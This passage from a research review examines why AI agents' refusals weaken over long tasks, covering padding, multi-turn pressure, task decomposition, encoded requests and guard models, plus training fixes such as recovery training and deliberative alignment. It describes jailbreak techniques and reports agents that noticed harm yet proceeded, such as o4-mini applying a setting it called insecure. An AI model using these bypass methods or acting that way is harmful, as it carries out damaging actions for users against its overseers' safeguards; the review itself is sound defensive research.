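The paper gives two different figures for Grok's refusal rate with 200,000 tokens. The rate is about 10% in the abstract, but the results section describes it as half the original 80%, which would be about 40%. The rate fell in either case, but it is uncertain by how much.

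At that length, Grok could no longer complete harmless tasks, and its performance on harmful ones collapsed too, so even a fall in its refusal rate to 10% would not mean it had become more dangerous. An agent that can no longer follow its task may neither refuse nor make progress.

Lost ability can also raise the refusal rate, because a model that can't find its task among 200,000 random tokens may reply that it is unable to help, and a judge could count that as a refusal. GPT-4.1-nano's harm score fell to about a third of its original level. Its score on harmless tasks halved, and the share of harmful tasks it didn't refuse fell from 95% to 60%. If the harmful tasks suffered the same loss of ability as the harmless ones, and refused tasks scored nothing, the harm score should fall to 0.5 × 60/95, or about 32% of its original level. This matches the result, so lost ability probably contributed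 at least as much as refusal. At 800,000 tokens, the model refused less than at 200,000 but performed even worse.

Hadeliya and colleagues also suspect that something other than safety training triggers some of the refusals. Grok refused some harmless tasks too. Comparing refusal rates on harmful and harmless tasks at each length would help show whether the agents were still judging harm. The refusal rates are hard to compare across models because a different judge with stricter instructions scored GPT-5, and the companies that provide access to the models may add their own safety filters.

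The kind of padding affected how much of the harmful tasks GPT-4.1-nano completed. It completed the most when the padding was fiction, followed by related text, random tokens and descriptions of other tasks. Some of those other tasks were harmful, so they may have caused refusals as well as confusion. For Grok, the kind of padding made little difference.

Performance fell faster in both models when the padding came after the task than before it. Padding after the task separates the instructions from the work, much as a growing history does in a real job. But a real history is made up of tool results and earlier decisions, many of which the agent needs, and it builds up gradually.

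### More text or more steps?

Long jobs also require more steps, each of which can go wrong. If an agent gets each step right with probability $r$, independently of the others, its chance of completing $H$ steps is

$$P(\text{success}) = r^H$$

With $r = 0.95$, the formula gives 90% for 2 steps and 44% for 16. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found that it fitted better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 model-task combinations. In one task, an agent had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with four links and 13% of the time with 16.

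Mittal gave nine models the same series of operations in three ways to separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of context length. When the operations arrived one at a time with the full history, each doubling of their number multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64. The factor was 0.67 when they all arrived in a single message, and 0.50 when they arrived one at a time with a shortened history. Shortening the history made the decline steeper, and Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline.

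The experiment supports the claim that shortening the history doesn't help more strongly than the claim that a long history does no harm. Cutting the history also removed the agent's own earlier work, which it may have needed. No condition added irrelevant text while keeping the number of operations fixed, and Hadeliya and colleagues found that adding such text can do great damage. The tasks were also synthetic, and most of the models were old.

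Mittal measured performance, not refusal, but the result affects how to interpret a harm score. An agent that never refuses will still complete fewer long harmful tasks than short ones because it makes mistakes. If a later version makes fewer mistakes, its harm score will rise even though it is no more willing to attempt harmful tasks.

### Earlier tasks can strengthen refusal

A longer history can also make agents safer. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, 2026) tested seven open models on 400 harmful requests after the models had completed between 0 and 20 ordinary tasks. It counted a response as safe if the agent neither carried out the harmful action nor showed an intention to do so.

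| Model | Safe with no earlier tasks | After 1 task | After 5 tasks | After 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.7% | 38.8% | 55.1% | 57.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.6% | 46.2% | 53.2% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1% | 45.6% | 57.6% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 59.1% | 62.2% | 74.8% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.1% | 60.2% | 62.8% | 67.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 61.8% | 67.7% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 82.9% | 87.7% | 90.0% | 91.8% |

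All seven improved. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate started almost as low as the 3% that Pan and colleagues found when it acted as an agent, and ended near the 58% they found when it acted as a chatbot. The requests were different, so the match may be a coincidence, but ordinary tasks might offset some of the effect of the tool descriptions. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

The users' earlier requests seem to matter more than the agent's earlier work. When Sun and colleagues kept the requests but replaced the agent's replies with random text, Llama-3.3-70B's share of safe responses rose from 24% to 80%. When they kept the replies and replaced the requests, it rose only from 24% to 26%. This doesn't hold for every model, since Qwen3.5-9B improved about equally in both conditions.

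Random replies may have improved safety partly by making the models less able to use tools for any purpose. With a history of random replies, Llama-3.1-8B's score on a test of harmless tool use fell from 82% to 53%. With a real history, the models' scores on two such tests changed by between −4 and +8 points, while safe responses to AgentHarm tasks rose by 23 points on average. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend giving an agent 5 to 10 ordinary tasks at the start of a session.

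A hostile user has the opposite effect. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with simulated users who kept pressing for a prohibited action. GPT-4o carried out such actions in 5% of cases when the user had one turn and in 22% over the full conversation. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model, the figures were 0% and 2%. Some agents that had refused later complied, and weaker models did so more often.

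More turns give a hostile user more attempts, as repeated sampling does with a single request. The user also adapted to the agent's replies. When Asif and colleagues prevented the user from adapting, GPT-4o's rate over the full conversation fell from 22% to 11%. The rise therefore doesn't show that refusals weaken as a task goes on. The content of the earlier turns seems to matter more than their number.

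### When an agent refuses halfway through

An agent that refuses after several actions may already have sent a message or collected private data. AgentHarm's refusal rate counts these late refusals the same as refusals at the start. When Hadeliya and colleagues separated the two, only a small share of refusals came after at least one tool call, but that share grew with longer padding, especially for Grok 4 Fast.

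In AgentHarm, the request is openly harmful, so the agent could have refused immediately. In other tasks, the harm appears only when the agent opens a file or web page, and that may be the earliest point at which it could refuse. A useful record of a late refusal would therefore include what the agent had already done and when it first saw evidence of harm.

In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested agents that controlled a desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. In each of the 300 tasks, the user's instruction was harmless but the circumstances were not. For example, an email attachment might contain malware. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused harm at least once in three attempts on 73.0% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 on 48.0%. The open models caused harm on most of the tasks and never refused.

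When the Claude models refused, they almost always did so at the first step. Ding and colleagues found only one or two refusals at each step after the fifth. If an agent had an independent 10% chance of recognising the harm at each of 15 steps, the refusals would be spread over many steps, and it would recognise the harm at least once in 79% of tasks. Ding and colleagues conclude that these models check a task when they first see it and rarely check again. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, blame training that supervises the final response and neglects the actions before it.

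The timing alone doesn't prove this, because some of the dangers were visible from the start. If an agent missed them then, it might keep missing them for the same reason. Records of individual tasks provide better evidence. In some, the agent ran a script without opening it, so it couldn't judge the contents. In others, it saw the harm and continued. Opus read abusive messages and forwarded them anyway, and it identified a gambling site but still wrote a guide to betting there.

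### Pursuing a task without judging it

In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) use 90 computer tasks to test agents for what they call blind goal-directedness, the tendency to pursue a user's goal whether or not it is safe, feasible or sensible in context. In some tasks, a harmless instruction leads to harmful material. Others leave out details that the agent should ask about or look up. Still others set a contradictory goal, such as turning off a firewall to improve security.

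On average, nine models showed the tendency in 80.8% of the tasks and completed the undesirable action in 41.3%. Claude Opus 4 showed the tendency least often, in 63.3% of tasks. Llama-3.2-11B showed it in 88.8% but completed the action in only 17.7%, so counting only completed actions would have made its lack of skill look like caution. These rates don't apply to everyday work, since the researchers refined the tasks in trial runs until they reliably produced the behaviour.

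The agents' written reasoning suggests several ways this happens. Some agents reasoned only about how to carry out the next action, such as where to click, and not about whether to do it. Others identified the problem but went ahead. o4-mini wrote that a file setting was insecure, recommended a safer one and then applied the insecure one. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that a request was unsafe and unrealistic, then justified continuing by saying that the user had asked for it.

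Instructions to pause and reflect before each step reduced the tendency from 63.3% to 21.1% in Claude Opus 4 and from 84.4% to 44.4% in GPT-4.1. These models can apparently judge many of the tasks but often don't unless prompted, much as the models in Shin's radiology experiment left out findings that seemed outside the question. But every task in the set called for caution, so the test can't show whether the instructions also made the agents refuse ordinary work.

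Judging a task is harder when an agent sees only part of it. In some systems, one model divides a job into subtasks and another carries them out. Ding and colleagues tested such a system, with GPT-5 dividing the work and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carrying it out. Sonnet caused harm on 92.7% of the tasks, compared with 73.0% when it worked alone. To find out why, they took 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused alone but had never refused in the divided system. In this second test, Sonnet caused harm on 27.9% of them when given the original instruction and 79.1% when given the full list of subtasks instead. Choosing tasks on which the divided system had already failed exaggerates this difference.

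The model that divided tasks into subtasks refused more often when the subtasks were larger, because they gave it more opportunity to detect the danger. It refused 5 of 80 tasks when each subtask allowed at most two actions, and 15 when it had to describe the whole task as a single subtask.

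## Can training make refusal last through a task?

Safety training consists mostly of examples in which someone asks for something harmful and the model declines at once. A model that decodes text, reasons at length or uses tools may not come across the harm until later, so it needs to be able to refuse after it has started. Research from 2024 found that ordinary safety training does little to teach this.

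### Safety training limited to the first tokens

Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their pretrained versions one token at a time. They gave both versions a harmful instruction followed by the beginning of a harmful answer, and measured how much their predictions for the next token differed:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} P_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, h_{<k}) \, \log \frac{P_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}{P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}$$

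Here $x$ is the instruction, $h_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before token $k$, and the sum covers every possible next token $v$. This quantity, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two predictions are identical. In Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, it was high for the first few tokens of the harmful answer and much lower after that, meaning the chat model's later predictions were much closer to those of a model without safety training.

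The opening words of an answer can replace most of refusal training. Prefilling pretrained Llama-2-7B's answers with a short refusal phrase reduced its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Nobody had trained this model to refuse, but text that opens with a refusal rarely goes on to provide the requested help.

Qi and colleagues think the cause is that models are rarely trained to refuse after starting a harmful answer. People who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning don't normally write half a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal produces almost no harmful openings, so training can rarely penalise what follows them.

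Late refusals are rare in practice too. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (Yuan et al., 2024) tested two Llama 3 chat models on 800 harmful prompts designed to prevent refusal. Within the first five tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model refused 478 times and the 70-billion-parameter model refused 441 times. Each model refused only twice after that.

### Practising recovery

The remedy that Qi and colleagues tested is to train on examples of recovery. Each example contains a harmful instruction $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and then a refusal $r$. The model learns to produce the refusal but not the harmful text before it. To keep its ordinary answers from changing, the researchers mixed in harmless instructions $x'$ with the model's original answers $y'$. Training minimises

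$$0.2 \times \mathbb{E}\left[-\log P_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\right] + 0.8 \times \mathbb{E}\left[-\log P_\theta(y' \mid x')\right]$$

In half of the examples, $k$ is 0, which makes them ordinary refusals. In the other half, $k$ is a random number from 1 to 100. The researchers used only 256 harmful instructions to train Llama-2-7B-Chat further, then tested it on 330 others. The table shows how often it gave harmful answers.

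| Test | Before | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Answer starts with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer starts with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Added text optimised to prevent refusal | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Recovery training did little damage to ordinary answers. On everyday instructions, a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before the training. The improvement in recovery was largest in the tests that most resembled the training. The harmful openings in these tests were at most 40 tokens long, well within the range of the training examples. An agent may have written thousands of harmless tokens before it meets a harmful instruction, which differs from recovering after a harmful sentence.

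### Refusing at any point

Yuan and colleagues also trained on harmful openings followed by refusals, but they added a second exercise. At every token of a harmful answer, the model practises predicting the word "sorry" as the next token. They call the combination decoupled refusal training, because it separates refusal from the start of the response. For one example, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P_\theta(r \mid x, h_{<k}) \; - \; \sum_{t=1}^{|h|} \log P_\theta(\text{sorry} \mid x, h_{<t})$$

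The first term is the recovery exercise, with a random $k$. The second has one term for each of the $|h|$ tokens in the harmful answer, so a 200-token answer trains the model to stop at each of 200 positions instead of at just one.

To see which exercise mattered, the researchers trained Llama-3-70B with each one separately and with both. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses. The programming task is also one of the four attacks in the next column.

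| Training | Programming task | Four attacks through the prompt | Two attacks with direct access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard refusals | 86.0 | 63.6 | 84.5 |
| Recovery exercise only | 88.0 | 55.8 | 30.5 |
| "Sorry" at every token only | 28.0 | 17.6 | 8.5 |
| Both | 21.5 | 11.8 | 3.0 |

The programming task is the most relevant to secondary tasks, because the harmful request becomes clear only as the model completes the code. Recovery examples alone didn't help on this task, while practising at every token cut harmful responses by about two-thirds. In the same tests, Qi and colleagues' recovery method did no better than 73%. Perhaps one switch to refusal per example mainly teaches a model to recover from text that is already harmful, while practice at every token also teaches it to stop when the harm first appears.

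In the versions trained with the new exercises, 50% to 55% of refusals came after the start of the response, compared with about 20% with standard training. The researchers report that the model nearly always stopped before giving any harmful steps.

The main drawback was over-refusal. Llama-3-70B refused 64.0% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, compared with 18.8% after standard training. When Yuan and colleagues added 200 borderline examples to the training data, this fell to 18.0%, but the average rate of harmful responses across all six attacks rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. The 200 examples came from the same collection as the test requests, so adding them may reduce over-refusal less on other kinds of borderline request.

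The training data contained only single exchanges. Yuan and colleagues expect the method to work in longer conversations but did not test this. An agent that refuses partway through a task would also have to stop its next tool call, but the method trains the model only to begin an apology.

### Reasoning about written rules

Recovery and decoupled training change when a model can refuse. The method in OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) also changes what the model does before deciding whether to refuse. Most earlier methods used written safety rules only to label or score answers, so the model had to infer the rules from examples. Deliberative alignment uses four stages to teach a reasoning model the text of the rules and how to apply them.

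1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They give a model a prompt along with the safety rules for that type of request. It writes a chain of thought that refers to the rules, followed by an answer. A reward model that can also see the rules scores the results, and the developers keep the good ones.
3. They remove the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what is left.
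4. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores new answers against the rules, so the model learns to use its chain of thought more effectively.

The third stage is the unusual one. If $s$ is the text of the rules, $x$ the prompt, $c$ the chain of thought and $y$ the answer, the training examples and the loss are

$$(c, y) \sim G(\,\cdot \mid s, x), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log P_\theta(c, y \mid x)$$

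The model $G$ is given the rules when it writes the example, but the model in training is not. The model in training has to learn the rules to reproduce reasoning that cites them. Developers can produce many examples cheaply because no person has to write or label the reasoning.

OpenAI illustrates the result with o1, its first large model of this kind. In the example, o1 receives an encoded request for help hiding a payment from the police. In its chain of thought, it writes out the decoded text, identifies it as a request for help with wrongdoing, recalls the relevant rule and notes that the encoding looks like an attempt to get around that rule. It then refuses.

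Writing out the decoded request would avoid the timing problem that Frank's experiments suggested. But this is a single example chosen by the developer, so it doesn't show how often o1 succeeds. There is also no matching harmless question in the same encoding, so we can't tell whether o1 would have answered one.

In OpenAI's tests, o1 resisted attacks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro without refusing harmless requests more often. This is encouraging but doesn't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment, because o1's other training also differed from that of those models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, points out that the attacks were designed against models without deliberative alignment, and expects new ones aimed at the chain of thought. *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024) also found o1 relatively safe but still vulnerable, especially to requests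 in mathematical form.

### Where reasoning about rules falls short

A model can learn to reason about safety and still give unsafe answers. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on safety reasoning written by seven larger or stronger reasoning models. A safer teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. Weak teachers also greatly reduced their students' general ability. The 14-billion-parameter student lost about half its performance on ordinary tests when it learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

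The students sometimes gave unsafe answers to requests they had learned to refuse. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful request and found that, for many requests where a single answer had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe.

The researchers attribute the unsafe answers to behaviour the students had before safety training. They fed each answer to a student's original and safety-trained versions and compared the activations at the last token. The two versions' activations were more alike for unsafe answers than for safe ones. This fits the idea that the old behaviour survives beneath the new reasoning. A simpler possible explanation is that the training added refusals, so any answer that wasn't a refusal might produce more similar activations in the two versions.

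Either way, the similarity helped in choosing among answers. When the researchers generated eight answers and kept the one least like the original model, attack success rates fell by an average of 28% to 35%, depending on the test. They fell by 22% to 48% in models that had also gone through reinforcement learning, so the inconsistency survived that stage too. But the selection lowered scores by 7.6% on maths and 11.4% on general knowledge, more than the "minimal" loss the paper describes. It also requires generating eight times as many answers. The same guard model filtered the training data, supplied the reward and judged the results, so the student models may have learned its blind spots.

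These small models learned from other models' reasoning, while OpenAI started with its own strong reasoning model. The results therefore show what can go wrong with the general approach, but not how often OpenAI's models fail. OpenAI's models also may not follow a rule they have learned. In Shayegani and colleagues' tests, o4-mini applied the file setting it had described as insecure.

Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that training on harmless maths or programming problems can lead a reasoning model to talk itself out of refusing harmful requests. For example, it may assume that the user has a good reason for asking. Such training rewards finding a way to complete the task, although it doesn't reward unsafe behaviour.

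Later training for other purposes can also weaken refusal. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they penalised changes to the first five tokens of its answers, the rate was 3.2% and the summaries were almost as good. Gemma's rate hardly changed even without the penalty. Developers who train a model for long tasks after safety training therefore have to test refusal again.

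### A safety analysis before the answer

Deliberative alignment trains a model to think about safety during its reasoning, but the answer may not follow the conclusion the model reaches there. Some newer methods add a check after the reasoning. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the model works out an answer and checks it for safety before giving a final response. Safe Trigger, the method in *Adaptive and Explicit &lt;safe&gt;* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2026), trains a model to write a separate safety analysis between the reasoning and the answer when a request looks risky.

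The idea came from an experiment with two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Miao and colleagues collected harmful requests that the models had answered, then asked each model to assess the safety of each request alongside its own reasoning. The models identified the risk in 45% to 100% of cases, depending on the test set.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. In the set where Qwen3-8B scored 100%, it had answered only one of the 200 requests (0.5%). The experiment also included no harmless requests, so a model that called every request risky would have scored 100% throughout. The results from the models after training are better evidence.

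Safe Trigger trains a model in two stages, using only responses the model generates itself. The first stage uses 10,000 ordinary requests, 10,000 harmful ones and 10,000 disguised harmful ones. The model learns to reason and answer as before on ordinary requests. For the other two groups, it learns to add an analysis of whether the request is risky, whether its reasoning has taken the risk into account, and how it should answer.

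The second stage uses direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The model writes four responses to each disguised harmful request, and each response receives a score:

$$R = F S\,(T + Q + w_a) + F(1-S)\,w_b + (1-F)\,S\,w_c$$

$F$ is 1 if the final answer is safe, $S$ is 1 if the response contains a safety analysis, $T$ is 1 if the reasoning considers safety sufficiently, and $Q$ is 1 if the analysis is thorough. Each is 0 otherwise. Because $w_a > w_b > w_c$, a safe answer with an analysis always scores higher than a safe answer without one, and both score higher than an unsafe answer with an analysis. An unsafe answer without an analysis scores 0. Miao and colleagues trained only on requests where the highest and lowest of the four scores were far apart.

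The table shows average results for four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. It includes SafePath, an earlier method that trains a model to begin its reasoning with a short safety note.

| Version | Harmful answers, plain requests | Harmful answers, disguised requests | General ability | Refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.2% | 27.2% | 0.765 | 3.5% |
| SafePath | 10.7% | 20.0% | 0.684 | 7.0% |
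| Safe Trigger, first stage | 5.7% | 11.7% | 0.765 | 4.2% |
| Safe Trigger, both stages | 3.6% | 7.8% | 0.764 | 3.6% |

Safe Trigger reduced harmful answers by more than two-thirds and barely increased refusals of harmless requests, even though those requests sounded harmful. It did better than SafePath on every measure. Safe Trigger's check at the end may work better than SafePath's note at the start, but the two methods also used different training data, so the comparison can't show whether that is the reason.

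The averages combine very different results from individual models. On one set of disguised requests, harmful answers fell from 32.5% to 1.5% in the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model but only from 35.4% to 27.1% in Qwen3-32B. The disguised training requests came from the same collection as this test set, so the Qwen result is particularly poor.

Safe Trigger adds little overhead because it is selective, but that selectiveness could be a weakness during a secondary task. The trained models wrote the analysis for nearly all harmful requests and almost never for ordinary ones, so a model has to detect some sign of risk before it starts the analysis that is supposed to identify the risk. The analysis can use the plain text if the model decodes a request in its reasoning, but the model may skip the analysis if it treats the request as a puzzle and detects no risk. Miao and colleagues did not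 test encoded requests or tasks with tools.

### Choosing training examples by the refusal cliff

Safe Trigger puts its analysis close to where some reasoning models lose their refusal signal, the drop that Yin and colleagues call the refusal cliff. They used the size of that drop to decide which examples to train on. For each harmful request, they took the highest refusal score that the probe found during the reasoning, $I$, and subtracted the score at the end, $I'$:

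$$\text{MS} = I - I'$$

A high score means that the model seemed ready to refuse and then lost that tendency. Yin and colleagues expected such requests to be the most useful for training, because the model only needs to keep a signal it already has. They ranked 40,000 safety examples by this score and trained two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on the top 700. The table compares the resulting rates of harmful answers with the rates from other ways of choosing examples.

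| Training data | Examples | Plain requests: Llama-8B | Plain requests: Qwen-7B | Disguised requests: Llama-8B | Disguised requests: Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| Everything | 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Chosen by keywords | 21,566 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| Chosen by a guard model | 5,616 | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| Chosen by the cliff | 700 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

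The 700 examples are about 1.7% of the collection, the share given in the paper's abstract. The introduction gives 1.3%, or about 520 examples, which matches none of these results.

Selecting examples by the cliff achieved most of the improvement with far less data, and the models lost less accuracy on a difficult knowledge test than with the full set. But training on the full set still produced safer models, most clearly on disguised requests. The comparison did not include a group trained on 700 random examples. Qi and colleagues got large improvements from 256 harmful instructions without any such selection, so a small random sample might have done nearly as well. The comparison also did not measure over-refusal.

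The ranking would probably miss many encoded requests. It favours examples where the refusal signal rises and then falls, but Frank found little sign of harm in encoded requests at the point where refusal normally begins. If the signal never rises, it can't fall, so the request gets a low score even though the model fails to refuse it.

### Does better training close the gap for encoded requests?

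Zhang and colleagues tested whether improvements from training carry over to encoded requests. They used three versions of Tülu-3-8B, released by the Allen Institute for AI from successive training stages: supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. All three start from the same pretrained weights, so the comparison avoids many of the differences between unrelated models. They gave each version the same 100 harmful and 100 matched harmless requests, in plain text and in look-alike characters, and calculated the harm gap, which is the difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests.

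| | Fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: harmful refused | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Plain: harmless refused | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Plain: harm gap | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Encoded: harmful refused | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Encoded: harmless refused | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Encoded: harm gap | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Shortfall under encoding | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

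Training raised the harm gap by 0.25 in plain text and by 0.26 under the encoding (margin of error 0.14 to 0.38). Nearly all of the improvement came from refusing fewer harmless requests. Tülu's training data includes harmless requests chosen to reduce over-refusal, and their effect evidently extended to encoded text. But because the two gaps grew about equally, the encoded gap was still 0.34 smaller than the plain-text gap after training, compared with 0.35 before.

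Zhang and colleagues describe the two conditions as improving in parallel, which is true of the start and end of training but not of the stages between. Preference optimisation produced most of the improvement in plain text but much less of it for encoded requests, so the shortfall for encoded requests grew to 0.50. Reinforcement learning then raised the harm gap by 0.17 for encoded requests and barely changed it for plain ones. The matching totals may therefore be partly a coincidence. With two other encodings, the harm gap rose by 0.30 and 0.36, but these figures are unreliable because too many responses merely repeated the encoded text.

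Counting only refusals of harmful encoded requests would not have shown this progress, because those refusals fell from 99 to 94 out of 100, a change that could be due to chance.

The comparison covers one training recipe and one small model, and it doesn't show whether training on encoded requests would remove the shortfall. Harmless examples greatly improved Tülu's judgment in plain text, so a natural next experiment would be to add matched harmful and harmless requests in several encodings to the training data, then test the model on an encoding left out of safety training.

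## Can safety be checked repeatedly while the model works?

Even a well-trained model may not check for harm again after it has decoded a request or opened a file, so a developer can add a check that runs while the model works. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) sorts such checks by whether a decision is made before the model writes anything, during its answer, or after it. For encoded requests, the check's input also matters. This can be a decoded version of the request, the model's own activations, or the text that a separate guard model receives.

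Attention sharpening also acts while the model is answering, but it doesn't determine whether anything is harmful. Safe Trigger works only if the model starts its safety analysis, whereas an outside check is started by the developer's program.

### Decoding the request first

Bin Safi tested a check that needs no extra model. The model first rewrites the encoded request in the language's usual script. The program then sends this rewriting back as a new request, and the model answers it. The test covered five models and three encodings, with 50 harmful requests for each of the 15 combinations. The share of lost refusals that returned is

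$$\frac{r_{\text{decoded}} - r_{\text{encoded}}}{r_{\text{usual}} - r_{\text{encoded}}}$$

where each $r$ is the refusal rate for one version of the same requests. For Gemma-3-4B and encoded Hindi, this is (86 − 34) / (100 − 34), or 79%, the best result. The table gives six of the 15 combinations. Its last column compares the model's rewriting with the correct text, character by character, on a scale from 0 to 1.

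| Model and language | Refused: encoded | Refused: after decoding | Refused: usual script | Accuracy of decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, Hindi | 34% | 86% | 100% | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-8B, Hindi | 30% | 62% | 92% | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-8B, English | 16% | 50% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Arabic | 48% | 54% | 98% | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-4B, Arabic | 6% | 0% | 94% | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, English | 74% | 42% | 98% | 0.54 |

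Refusal rose in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and language, stayed the same in one and fell in three. All five models refused more often in Hindi, which they decoded well. In Arabic, which has no fixed spelling in Latin letters, three models refused more often, but only by three to five requests out of 50, which could be chance. Across all 15 combinations, the share of refusals that returned correlated with decoding accuracy at 0.62. Without Llama-3.2-3B's result in English, by far the most extreme, the correlation would still be about 0.58.

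Poor decoding defeats the method because the model answers only its own rewriting. If it turns the one harmful word into a harmless one, it has nothing left to refuse. Llama-3.2-3B refused 74% of the encoded English requests when it saw them directly, but only 42% when it rewrote them first, because it garbled many of them. This is less dangerous than the drop suggests, since the model then answers the garbled request. Specific harmful content appeared in at most 2% of the answers for any combination. An attacker would gain more from a rewriting that kept the useful meaning but lost the words that trigger a refusal.

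A program could avoid the drop by checking both the original and the rewritten text and refusing if the model refuses either one, but this might also increase over-refusal. The experiment used no harmless requests, so it can't show whether decoding improves the harm gap or only makes models refuse more.

### Decoding for a guard model

A guard model can also be given a decoded version of the request. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) added a decoding step to the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 in *DecipherGuard*. Ordinary software recognises three known disguises and reverses them before the guard reads the text. The researchers also fine-tuned the guard on examples of ten kinds of attack, including these three. For the three disguises, the share of harmful requests blocked rose from 2.6% to 98.7%, from 4.8% to 84.9%, and from 32.7% to 76.3%. The new system wrongly blocked 1.12% of 2,000 harmless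 requests, up from 0.13% with the original guard.

The decoding step contributed less than these figures suggest. Across all ten attacks, the original guard blocked 57.7% of requests. It blocked 76.2% with decoding alone, 92.3% with fine-tuning alone, and 94.1% with both. The three disguises made up 30% of the test. To reach 92.3%, the guard with fine-tuning alone must have blocked at least 74% of the disguised requests without decoding them, even if it blocked every other request.

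That guard may have learned to block the disguise itself. Every example in its fine-tuning data was labelled "unsafe", and all the harmless test requests were in plain English, so the 1.12% doesn't measure how it treats a harmless question in disguise. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and also leave the guard's running overhead, unfamiliar disguises and tool use for later work.

### Guards that cannot read and guards that do not act

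Two guard models can respond very differently to the same encoded text. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard from the Allen Institute for AI, on 100 harmful prompts and 100 matched harmless ones in 19 encodings. In plain text, the guards blocked 98 and 99 of the harmful prompts. In one encoding, Llama Guard blocked 85 and WildGuard blocked none. But Llama Guard also blocked 53 of the harmless prompts in that encoding, which makes its 85 less impressive.

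WildGuard may have failed to decipher those prompts, in which case they would need decoding first, or it may have detected the harm and still labeled them "safe".

To tell these failures apart, the researchers trained a linear probe on the guard's activations for plain prompts, then applied it unchanged to the activations for the encoded versions. They compared the probe's output with the guard's verdict. If the probe indicates harm but the verdict is "safe", this suggests that the guard's activations represent the harm but its verdict does not reflect it.

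Most of the apparent cases failed closer checks. At first, the probe seemed to detect harm in 17 of the 19 encodings for Llama Guard and 12 for WildGuard. In one of them, Llama Guard appeared to read 77 of the 100 harmful prompts and block none. But the Llama model that shares its origins could not decode any prompts in that encoding, so the probe was probably responding to something else. For example, harmful prompts were longer on average, and encoding preserved the difference. The probe could also recognise individual prompts from its training. After the researchers controlled for these problems, only three encodings remained for Llama Guard and four for WildGuard.

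The encoding on which the two guards differed was not among them, so it is still unknown whether WildGuard could read those prompts. The best evidence that a guard can read a harmful prompt without flagging it comes from another encoding, which both guards mostly handled well. Llama Guard missed 17 of the 100 harmful prompts and appeared to have read about 8 of those. WildGuard missed 29 and appeared to have read about 7. The researchers regard both counts of prompts read as lower bounds, but they haven't shown that the guards could have used what the probe found to reach their verdicts.

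On true ciphers, neither guard blocked more than 2 harmful prompts in 100, and the probe could not show why. A guard that reads the answer can check it more easily if it is in plain text, as Maskey and colleagues found with GPT-4o. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends filters that can decode common encodings and consider earlier turns, alongside monitors inside the model.

### Reopening the answer

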